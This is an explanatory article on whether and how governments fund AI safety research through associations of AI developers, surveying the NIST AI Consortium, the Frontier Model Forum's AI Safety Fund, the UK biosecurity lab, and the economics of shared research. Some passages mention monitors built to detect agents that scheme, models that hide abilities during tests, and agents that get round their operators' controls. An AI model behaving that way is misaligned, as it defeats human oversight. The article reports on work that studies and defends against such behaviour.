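# Public funding of AI safety research through developers' consortia

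## What it means to pay for AI safety research through a developers' consortium

AI safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), security, and the prevention of misuse. Governments, charities and the companies that build AI all pay for some of it. A government that wants more of this research can fund it through a developers' consortium, a body made up mainly of companies that build the technology. The consortium does, funds or coordinates research on its members' collective behalf. An industry association counts as a consortium if it does this work. In AI, the most important members are the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models.

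No government is known to pay an association of frontier developers for safety research. The AI bodies that exist in 2026 run on members' dues, donations or unpaid cooperation with a public agency. Most of the evidence on this kind of funding comes from semiconductors, cars, medicines, energy and defence, where governments have paid for research through industry bodies for decades. That evidence applies imperfectly to AI safety research. Chipmakers who joined a consortium and the government that helped to pay for it both wanted better chips, whereas safety research can produce results that a developer would rather not have, such as a finding that a model is not ready for release.

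### Who pays, who chooses and who does the work

The phrase "industry-led research" can mean that companies paid for the research, chose the projects, or had their staff do the work. The main funding routes combine these roles differently.

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | Government | A public agency, usually with outside reviewers | Universities, non-profits, sometimes companies |
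| Government institute | Government | The institute's leadership, under ministers | The institute's own staff |
| Consortium that does research itself | Government and member companies | The members, within terms the government sets | Consortium staff and staff on loan from members |
| Consortium that passes grants on | Government and member companies | The members, or a panel they appoint | Universities, non-profits or member companies |

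One public body can use two of these routes at once. The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers, and its Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000 to researchers worldwide, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

The American chip industry has tried both kinds of consortium. Sematech, which chipmakers founded in 1987 with federal support, ran its own research plant in Texas. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, founded in 1982, instead pays universities to do the research. It is an intermediary, a body that passes money on to those who do the work. Where the money is public, a charity or a research council can play the same role. An AI safety consortium that did its own research could give its staff close access to its members' unreleased models, but the members would also get the results first. University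 researchers on a consortium grant would not work for the developers whose models they study, though they would still have to ask those developers for their next grant.

A body can get much of its backing from developers without being a developers' consortium. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes £100m of government funding and up to £200m in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers supply up to two-thirds of the backing, but the lab will be an independent non-profit, not an association of its corporate backers.

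### The legal forms

A grant is public money given for a stated purpose, with no product owed to the government in return. The applicant proposes the work and, if the agency accepts, reports on progress and keeps accounts that auditors can inspect. Grants are not inherently limited to universities, so a government could make one to a consortium and let the consortium divide it into smaller grants.

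A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a US contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners share staff, facilities and results. The partners may pay the laboratory, but it may not pay them, so a CRADA can bring developers together to work with a public laboratory but cannot subsidise them. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) lists CRADAs among the ways companies and universities work with the federal government's AI testing centre. Its example is an agreement with OpenMined, which builds privacy software, on evaluating a model without exposing its training data or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

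The US government can fund a consortium through an other transaction agreement, a contract that is exempt from most procurement and grant rules. The name comes from statutes that let certain agencies enter into transactions "other than" ordinary contracts and grants. The agency and the recipient can negotiate who owns inventions, how to keep the accounts and how to split the cost. The Defense Department often signs one agreement with a whole consortium and then funds projects by its members under it.

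A levy is a compulsory charge on every firm in an industry, earmarked for a shared purpose. With a matched levy, the government adds public money in proportion to what the charge raises. Australia funds much of its farm research this way, with a ceiling on the public share. Americans call these levies "checkoffs", and theirs usually come without a public match. The Department of Commerce has one for concrete blocks, which the House Appropriations Committee (2026) described as an industry-led programme for the research and promotion of concrete masonry products. Manufacturers have to pay for the programme they lead, and its research and advertising share a budget.

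The European joint undertaking goes furthest in giving an industry association a role under public law. It is an EU body with its own budget and legal personality, run jointly by the European Commission and one or more industry associations. An EU regulation fixes what each side must contribute over a period of years. The EU pays in cash, and companies contribute largely through their own staff's work. The joint undertaking funds research projects through competitions, and the winning teams typically include both companies and universities.

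### The vocabulary of the dispute

Suppose a developer finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test, and publishes it. Rival companies can use the method, and the public is safer whichever company's model it uses. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit of one party's research that goes to others who did not pay for it. A rival that adopts the method but contributes nothing to the cost of such research is free-riding. The economic argument for subsidy begins with spillovers, because a company that keeps only part of the benefit of its research has reason to do less of it than society as a whole would want.

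Under a matching rule, the government pays only if industry contributes a stated amount, such as one pound for each pound of public money. Looser arrangements are sometimes called matching too. The Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead in new AI arms race* reports that the British government committed £8.22m to its Laboratory for AI Security Research when it launched the laboratory in 2024, and invited industry to add more. An invitation doesn't make the public money depend on industry's contribution, so a company loses nothing by declining.

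Companies can contribute their share in kind, through staff time, computing, model access or data, instead of in cash. For the AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI is to provide £100m in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100m in credits, access and technical support. The Cabinet Office adds these contributions to the public cash to reach its figure of up to £300m in backing. But a credit valued at the price customers pay may cost the company much less to provide. A matching rule that accepts in-kind contributions therefore needs to set out how they are valued, or members can meet their share for less than its stated value.

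Additionality is the research that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose the members of a consortium would have spent $30m on shared safety research without a subsidy. The government contributes $10m, and total spending comes to $34m. The subsidy has added $4m of research, or 40 cents for each public dollar, and the other $6m has replaced money that the companies would have spent anyway. If the total had been $45m, each public dollar would have added $1.50 of research. Nobody observes the $30m, so it has to be estimated, and the companies best placed to estimate it are the ones asking for the subsidy.

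Capture occurs when a publicly funded programme shifts towards its industry members' interests and away from its public purpose. A consortium might spend its safety budget on stopping models from refusing harmless requests, which also makes them easier to sell, and never study whether the newest models should be sold at all. This can happen without anyone intending it, simply because the people on the project committee know their own employers' problems best.

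### What governments spend on their own institutes

Any subsidy to a consortium would compete with or exist alongside the public institutes that already test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best funded of these. A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in September 2026 put its annual budget at about £66m and reported that the government gave it £240m in 2025. The annual figure is the columnist's, not an official one, but it is consistent with the £240m if that sum covers between three and four years.

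In October 2026, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, HM Treasury announced an additional £120m for the AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the same sum among the measures in the Budget as delivered. The Treasury gave no period for the £120m, although it specified three years for a smaller award to another institute. The £120m would raise the AI Security Institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

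The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory. Cummings reported that CAISI was allocated $55m for fiscal 2026, the most in its history, but most other accounts give about $10m.

Congressional negotiators set out how agencies are to spend their money in a joint explanatory statement. The statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for all of NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* also treats the $10m as part of the $55m. Cummings's breakdown assigns $10m to CAISI's operations too, so her headline wrongly attributes all of NIST's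 AI research money to the centre. The $10m was not a record, since CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), put the centre at $11.0m in June, slightly above the statement's ceiling.

The figure for fiscal 2027 is undecided. The administration has asked for $28.0m. The House Appropriations Committee proposed up to $15m, which would also have to cover a NIST grant programme on security for AI chips. A separate bill to establish CAISI in law would give it $20m a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI probably needed closer to $100m. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*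 (2026) was still a draft on 12 November.

Estimates of the funding gap between the two institutes differ. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the British institute's £66m is about $88m, or eight or nine times CAISI's $10m. Both budgets are tiny compared with the companies'. CNA also reported that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, which is over a thousand times CAISI's budget.

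These proportions make the consortium route look odd at first. A subsidy of $50m a year would be several times CAISI's whole budget, but trivial to the largest developers. Although it could pay for a good deal of research, it would hardly be enough to change how those companies behave, and a taxpayer might fairly wonder why the companies needed it.

### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of the consortium route answer that developers already have the money, the models, the computing power and many of the people that safety research needs, but each has reason to hold back work that benefits its rivals. On this view, public money pays them to do that work jointly and share the results.

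Others would give public research money to government institutes, universities and independent non-profits rather than to developers. They may accept the argument above about spillovers, but they object to letting companies choose or carry out publicly funded research into the dangers of their own products.

Another argument is that developers should pay, through a levy or a legal duty to do the research themselves, because they create the risk and can afford to. This does not settle who chooses the research. A levy could finance a government institute, which would satisfy both groups of critics, or a consortium that the developers run, much as the concrete-block manufacturers run theirs.

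These positions differ on four questions, and the record of older schemes provides evidence on each. The first is whether the subsidy adds research or funds work that members would have done anyway. If they would have done most of it, the case for paying them is weak however good the work is. The second is who decides what is studied and published, since a consortium could add a great deal of research and still leave out whatever embarrasses its members. The third is whether the research continues when public money ends. Supporters sometimes present a subsidy as a way to start cooperation that companies will later sustain themselves, and that prediction can be checked against what other industries did. The fourth is who may join, who owns the results and who checks the spending. A small developer or a university shut out of membership may get no use from research that its taxes helped to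 fund.

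## AI consortia and joint funds as they stand in 2026

### The NIST AI Consortium

The US government runs a consortium that AI developers can join, and it pays them nothing. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 as a companion to the new AI Safety Institute. NIST, which houses the consortium, had received more than 600 letters of interest. The consortium began with over 200 members, drawn from AI developers, companies that use AI, universities and civil society groups, and has since grown to more than 280. Developers are one group among several, so it is not strictly a developers' consortium, but it gives some idea of what a government can get from developers without a subsidy.

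Members join by signing a CRADA, under which NIST cannot pay them. At the launch, each member owed NIST $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. If all 280 paid, that would bring in $280,000 a year, which might keep a small office going but would not fund a research programme. Neither the 2026 call for members nor NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* mentions a fee, though the agreement may set one. NIST does ask members for expertise, along with models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, and space for workshops. Each organisation pays its own staff to work with NIST's, which is a much greater burden for a small non-profit than for a large developer.

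NIST decides what the consortium works on. It tells applicants that it may change the consortium's activities to suit its own and the government's priorities, and in May 2026 it made major changes. It dropped "safety" from the name, which became the NIST AI Consortium, and announced that the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of American AI. In 2023, NIST had invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" to join. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* attributed the change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 policy document, and to a wider retreat from the word "safety". Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment accepting the new terms.

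NIST has since changed the wording again, and now invites organisations to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence". The new term does not make the project more ambitious than the one NIST described in May. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

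The new name also makes the work sound more different than it is. Six task groups were to carry out the reorganised consortium's research, and most of their subjects still count as evaluation or security:

- One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which then go to the private bodies that set standards.
- Another looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
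- A third helps to build tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in a NIST testing programme called ARIA.
- A fourth works with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models.
- A fifth designs standard templates for documenting models, datasets and tests.
- The last shares methods for evaluating AI in chemical and biological security. NIST had run such a group before and restarted it.

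A government that runs a consortium itself has less reason to worry that companies will steer it, but the members risk a change in government priorities. After one such change, organisations that had joined a safety consortium in 2024 were by 2026 members of one for innovation and adoption.

The consortium's output is hard to determine. NIST promised in 2024 that the work would be open and transparent, but FedScoop reported that by May 2026 NIST had published no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST now promises members a full list of activities and outcomes, but the amended agreement restricts what they can tell anyone else. Members may publish a set statement that they are collaborating with NIST and may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August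 2026, which suggests that little was happening before then.

The consortium's one visible contribution since then is feedback on ten voluntary practices that NIST and two other federal agencies issued in October. The practices are for incidents in which AI agents, during training or testing, act without instruction and get round their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the feedback came from the consortium's Task Group 8, which covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. No such group appeared among the six in May, so NIST has added at least one, on a subject close to the centre of AI safety. But commenting on a government document is a small output for a body of this size, and outsiders cannot see what the comments changed.

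Public control of a research body doesn't guarantee that the public will see its results. NIST's own testing centre, formerly CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head.

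### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is much closer to a developers' consortium. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry body for the safety of the most capable models. Some of its work is coordination by the members' own staff. In its first months it agreed on a common definition of red teaming (a structured attempt to make a system do harm, to find its weaknesses), collected case studies from members, and began developing a process for members to tell one another about dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities.

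The Frontier Model Forum also set up a grant fund in October 2023. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitment at over $10m. The money came from the four companies and four philanthropic backers: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum announced only the total, so the companies' share could be large or small.

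The founders' motives were partly political. A few months earlier, the companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. The Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that commitment. The fund's main purpose was to pay independent researchers to develop new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum's lists of funders include no governments.

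The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the grants at first, with an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience. Company staff could therefore influence the choice of projects but did not control it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the founders' own association, took over the fund. Researchers who study the founders' models now apply to the Forum for money.

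The AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists every recipient in the second round. The fund received over 100 proposals and awarded more than $5m to eleven organisations, an average of more than $450,000 each. The recipients include three universities in the United States, one in Canada, several non-profits and a few small companies, but no frontier developer.

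Most of the projects involve testing. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect when an AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its users did not give it. These "black box" monitors rely on the agent's behavior and don't need access to the model's internals. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out the steps of a large-scale attack. The University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, which can show how much the AI adds to what they could already do.

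Several of these projects could produce results that a developer would dislike, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies only fund harmless research. But we can infer little from them about the Forum's judgement, because the calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian still ran the fund, and the Forum hasn't published who made the final selection or when. The first test of the new arrangement will be how the Forum spends the remaining money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, that money is for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks.

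The fund can't have much money left. In December 2025 the Forum still gave the total as over $10m, the same figure as at the launch, so it seems nobody has made a large addition since. Anthropic's operating expenses last year came to about $10m every seven hours. The fund shows that rival developers can pool money and pay outsiders to examine their models, but it has cost them almost nothing, and nobody knows whether they would do it on a larger scale.

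A government could test the consortium route cheaply by adding money to this fund. About nine in ten applicants in the second round received no funding, and some of them presumably had good projects. The government would first want to know who sits on the selection panel, and would probably want an outside administrator again.

### Company credits for public projects

Developers have contributed far more computing than cash. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab are largely in credits, and two other companies are providing help with no stated monetary value. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reported that Google DeepMind's biosecurity experts will do research with the lab and that the lab will have access to the company's Gemini models. Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will supply its models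 and expertise.

The lab's own scientists are to do most of the work, together with public bodies and universities. If the lab is independent in the usual sense, its leaders will choose the projects. The government announced the lab in October 2026, so it has produced nothing yet. Part of its programme would fall outside AI safety research. Detecting biological threats made with AI is misuse prevention, and speeding up vaccine development is a benefit of AI that has little to do with whether the models are safe.

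Only the public £100m can pay for whatever the lab needs, such as salaries and laboratory benches. The credits from OpenAI and Anthropic can be spent only on each company's own services. Scientists at the lab will therefore find those two companies' models cheap to use and most others comparatively expensive, and they may well design their experiments accordingly, even if neither company interferes. This matters less for vaccine research than it would for a study comparing the safety of different developers' models.

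The American example is much larger and less focused on safety. The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, and more than a dozen federal agencies now take part. In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring in companies, partly through working groups. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised about $700 million between them.

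OpenAI's share alone is about twenty times the entire AI Safety Fund. The credits may cost OpenAI much less than their stated value, but not by enough to explain the gap. Companies have a commercial reason to give their tools to thousands of government scientists, who may keep using them after the credits run out. They have less to gain commercially from supporting outside researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in models.

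Genesis has also put public money into teams that include companies. Alongside the consortium, the Energy Department ran a funding call worth $293m. Large teams had to include a private-sector partner, and the department encouraged small teams to do so. Wilkinson found that companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards. That count doesn't show how much of the money the companies received, since a partner can join a team and cover its own costs. The requirement for large teams does show that the US government is willing to make industry participation a condition of an AI research grant. It has done so for science in general, but nobody has yet attached the same condition to a comparable fund for AI safety.

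### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an AI standards body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

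Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who expected the group to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the group's tentative name and added that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government went any further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

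The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. None of these accounts lists research grants among its functions, so it looks more like a regulator than a research funder.

The authority could still end up paying for some research. 李 reported that it would set the benchmarks that decide which models need an evaluation, and someone would have to develop those benchmarks. The planners were also debating whether the authority should test models itself. Some of them doubted that the government's testing centre had the resources for the growing amount of work, and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that measures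 what AI systems can do, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has advised the government's centre. Their inclusion suggests that the authority might do more than write rules, but this is weak evidence because the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

Hassabis thought the money would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to attract good technical staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. It's not clear how the companies would raise it. FINRA is funded largely by fees from the firms it regulates, which it can collect because American law requires most brokerage firms to join. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also oversees it. The AI companies' plan so far includes neither compulsory membership nor federal oversight, so a developer that disliked its share of the cost, or its test results, could presumably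 leave.

It is also not settled who could join. The planners did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or the many developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download), although these developers could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 also cited a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who doubted the effort and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public worry.

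If the authority does open, it will be an obvious candidate for public money because it would bring the main developers together and might have its own testing staff. Paying it to do safety research would be awkward, though, because the government would be funding the body that certifies the auditors of its own members.

### The nearest cases of public money for developers' safety research

Public funding for safety research by an industry's own companies is easier to find in the car industry than in frontier AI. Germany's KI Absicherung project (roughly "safeguarding AI") ran from 2019 to 2022 and focused solely on how a carmaker can show that a neural network reliably detects pedestrians. An engineer can check an ordinary program against a written specification, but a network learns from examples, and no one can write down in advance everything a pedestrian might look like.

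The German car industry's association, the VDA, started the project through its initiative for automated and connected driving. The budget was about €41m, and the federal economics ministry paid a little under half of it. Volkswagen led some two dozen partners, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as its deputy. The rest were mainly other carmakers, suppliers, technology firms and universities.

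The partners generated artificial street scenes in which they knew exactly where every pedestrian stood and could change the light, clothing or background. They used these scenes to find where networks failed, and developed ways to measure and reduce each weakness. They then tried to build a safety argument, a structured case in which specific evidence supports each claim about the system. They published much of this work, including an open-access book in 2022. The work produced a set of methods but did not lead directly to an approved car.

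This is the best precedent in AI for what supporters of the consortium route have in mind. Rival companies worked together on the failures of a technology they all wanted to sell, the government shared the cost, and outsiders can read much of what they learned. However, the precedent is limited in two ways. First, the VDA brought the partners together, but the ministry paid its grants to the partners rather than giving the VDA a lump sum to divide among them. Second, the carmakers needed the results because they can't put an automated car on the road without convincing an authority that it is safe. A frontier developer can usually release a model without anyone's permission, so it has less to gain from proving that the model is safe.

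The European Union's partnership on AI, data and robotics is far bigger and looser. Its industry side is the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra), which five European research and industry networks founded in 2021. The Commission planned to contribute up to €1.3 billion over the decade, and Adra's side committed to invest the same amount. Much of that private share is what companies and laboratories spend on their own related work.

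Adra draws up a research agenda and advises the Commission, but it doesn't hold the money. The Commission writes the calls for proposals, has independent experts judge the applications, and pays the winners directly. The EU calls this a co-programmed partnership, and it gives industry less control than a joint undertaking does. Trustworthy AI is one of many themes on Adra's agenda, and European universities, institutes and industrial firms are much more prominent in the association than the companies that build the most capable models. A European robot-maker can win a grant to make its machines safer. In a broad sense, this is public funding of a developer's safety research, but it is very different from paying OpenAI and its rivals to study deception in their models.

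### Does any government already do this?

A counterexample to the claim that no government pays an association of frontier developers for safety research would have to meet three conditions: the funder is a government, the recipient is an association of frontier developers, and the money is for safety research.

| Body or scheme | Does a government put money in? | Does the money go to an association of frontier developers? | Is it for AI safety research? |
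|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Only through NIST's own staff and costs | No | Largely |
| AI Safety Fund | No | No, to outside researchers | Yes |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Yes, £100m | No, to an independent non-profit | Partly |
| Genesis Mission funding call | Yes, $293m | No, to research teams | No, science in general |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None planned | Not yet founded | Perhaps some testing |
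| KI Absicherung | Yes, nearly half of about €41m | No, to carmakers and their partners | Yes, for one function of a car |
| EU partnership with Adra | Yes, up to €1.3bn | No, to winners of EU calls | One theme among many |

None of them does. The UK's Alignment Project doesn't either, since there companies contribute to a fund that the government runs.

The evidence that governments do not fund safety research through developers' consortia is weakest for China. The main Chinese developers belong to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which coordinates safety commitments and evaluations, and a state research academy provides its secretariat. This public support seems to pay for coordination and testing by the academy's staff, and there is no sign that it pays the companies to do safety research. But Chinese public bodies publish less about such arrangements than British or American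 ones do, so a subsidy could exist without foreign researchers noticing.

Governments also pay individual frontier developers, in much larger amounts than most of these schemes involve. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each to develop AI for national security. OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction agreement", which can also cover a consortium. An American agency with the money could use the same kind of contract to pay a group of developers for safety research, if they were willing.

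## The case for paying through a developers' consortium

Supporters of such a contract point out that a developer has to spend a lot on safety research before it gets any result, and that the cost is the same whether one company uses the result or ten do. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that high upfront costs and large spillovers together lead frontier developers to do too little exploratory safety research, which looks for new methods instead of improving existing ones.

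The case for public money is strongest for research on rare and severe harms, and weak for research that also helps to sell the product. A model that makes things up loses customers, so Trout expects developers to spend heavily on fixing that without any help. Developers have less incentive to prevent rare disasters, because making a very unlikely catastrophe even less likely gives them little to show their customers, and their investors want growth this year.

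Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased decisions among its examples, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But the survey doesn't show why companies do less safety research than experts want. Trout also blames the race for market share. If that is the main cause, a subsidy would help less, because a developer in a hurry is short of time rather than money.

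*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the size of the upfront costs. In it, 53 specialists rated areas of AI reliability and security research on their importance, and on whether an extra $10m over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on progress. Some involved security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's weights, and others involved understanding what happens inside a model. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. The whole AI Safety Fund began with about $10m, which respondents thought was too little for significant progress in these areas.

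For other work, the same survey supports small grants to outsiders. Six of the ten highest-rated areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, and respondents thought $10m could achieve a lot there. Only three to nine people rated each of the top five areas.

### Three developers and one result

Suppose a safety result would be worth $5m to each of three developers, whoever pays for it, and $10m to the public, for a total of $25m. The cost determines whether the government should help pay for it.

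| Cost of the research | Would one developer pay alone, to gain $5m? | Would all three pay together, to gain $15m? | Is it worth doing, for a total gain of $25m? | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12m | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| $20m | No | No | Yes | At least $5m |
| $30m | No | No | No | None justified |

When the bill is $12m, no developer pays it alone, but if the three split it, each pays $4m and gains $1m overall. They need a way to make the agreement and competition law that allows it, but they don't need public money.

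If the research costs $20m, the developers' combined gain of $15m no longer covers it. A subsidy of $5m lets them break even, and the public pays $5m for a gain of $10m. The public would come out ahead with any subsidy below $10m, so the developers can bargain for more than they need, and only they know what the result is worth to them.

If the research cost $30m, the developers would do it with a subsidy of $15m, but the public would be paying $15m for something worth $10m. A subsidy is therefore justified only in the middle case, which with these gains is research costing between $15m and $25m.

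In the same example, whether free-riding is a problem depends on the project's cost. At $12m the project needs all three developers, since any two would gain only $10m between them. At $9m, two developers could cover the cost and still profit, so each would prefer to get the result free while the other two pay. All three may then wait for the others. A government could break the deadlock by offering a small contribution on condition that all three join.

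In *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, Katz and Ordover (1990) argue more generally that companies that cooperate keep adding research until another dollar no longer raises their combined profits. Because consumers gain from research too, even a consortium of every company in an industry would normally stop earlier than society would want. Katz and Ordover cite estimates that in 1981 the return to society on research was roughly twice the companies' own return in chemicals, and about ten times the companies' own return in scientific instruments. A similar estimate for AI safety would have to put a value on disasters that didn't happen.

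The argument fails when a result would hurt the developers. Suppose a $6m study might show that their models aren't ready for release. Each developer expects to lose $2m from it, and the public would gain $20m. The study is worth doing, but the developers would want $12m to do it, twice its cost. The government would do better to pay outsiders $6m, as long as they could do the study without the developers' help.

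### When rivals share research

The example assumes that no developer minds its rivals having the result. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, dropped that assumption. They modelled two companies that sell the same product and can each pay for research that makes it cheaper to produce. The cost to company *i* of making one unit is

*cᵢ* = *A* − *xᵢ* − β*xⱼ*

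Here *A* is the cost before any research, *xᵢ* is the company's saving from its own research, and *xⱼ* is its rival's saving from the rival's own research. The spillover, β, is the fraction of the rival's saving that the company gets for free. It ranges from 0, where the company gains nothing from its rival's research, to 1, where it gains as much from that research as from its own.

One company's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs through spillover, but it also harms the rival by lowering the company's own costs, which makes it a stronger competitor. In this model the two effects cancel out when β is 0.5. When β is higher, the research helps the rival on balance. A company acting alone ignores that benefit, but two companies that set their research budgets together to maximise their joint profit take it into account and do more research. When β is below 0.5, the research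 harms the rival on balance, so they agree to do less.

With illustrative values for demand and the cost of research (*b*γ = 4 in the paper's notation), the equations give about 60 per cent more research when the companies cooperate than when they don't if β is 0.8, but about 36 per cent less if β is 0.2. Even at 0.8, the best amount for society is about three times what the cooperating companies choose, although that ideal also assumes they produce more than competing companies would. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin point out that companies may not need a subsidy to start cooperating, because cooperation is profitable. In their model, a subsidy would pay for the research that the cooperating companies still leave undone.

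The model concerns research that lowers production costs, so it applies to safety research only by analogy, and the value of β for safety research is a matter of judgement. In a 1990 erratum under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggested that general, early-stage research tends to spill over more than work on a specific product. Exploratory safety research fits that description if developers publish it, but they can keep a result secret, which lowers β.

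According to *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986), an industry-wide agreement tends to benefit society when its members do not compete hard, the research would leak to other firms anyway, sharing it is technically easy, and it is basic research rather than product development. Exploratory safety research arguably meets the last three conditions, but it fails the first badly because frontier developers compete for the same customers.

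Katz also found that when companies license their results to one another for free but don't share costs, each dollar of research achieves more, but the companies innovate less. A rule requiring developers to share their safety findings could therefore reduce the number of findings. Supporters of a consortium can fairly claim that it avoids this problem by pooling costs as well.

They also argue that some research barely affects competition. Katz and Ordover give the example of pollution controls, whose benefits car buyers don't notice. They reviewed 159 joint ventures that American companies registered between 1985 and 1989 under a law that limited their antitrust risk. Many did environmental or safety research, or worked on meeting government requirements. Companies seem quite willing to cooperate on such subjects, but registration gave them legal protection and no money, so this is better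 evidence for cooperation than for subsidy. Companies can also use cooperation to slow research down. American carmakers allegedly used an earlier joint project on smog to hold back work on cleaner exhausts.

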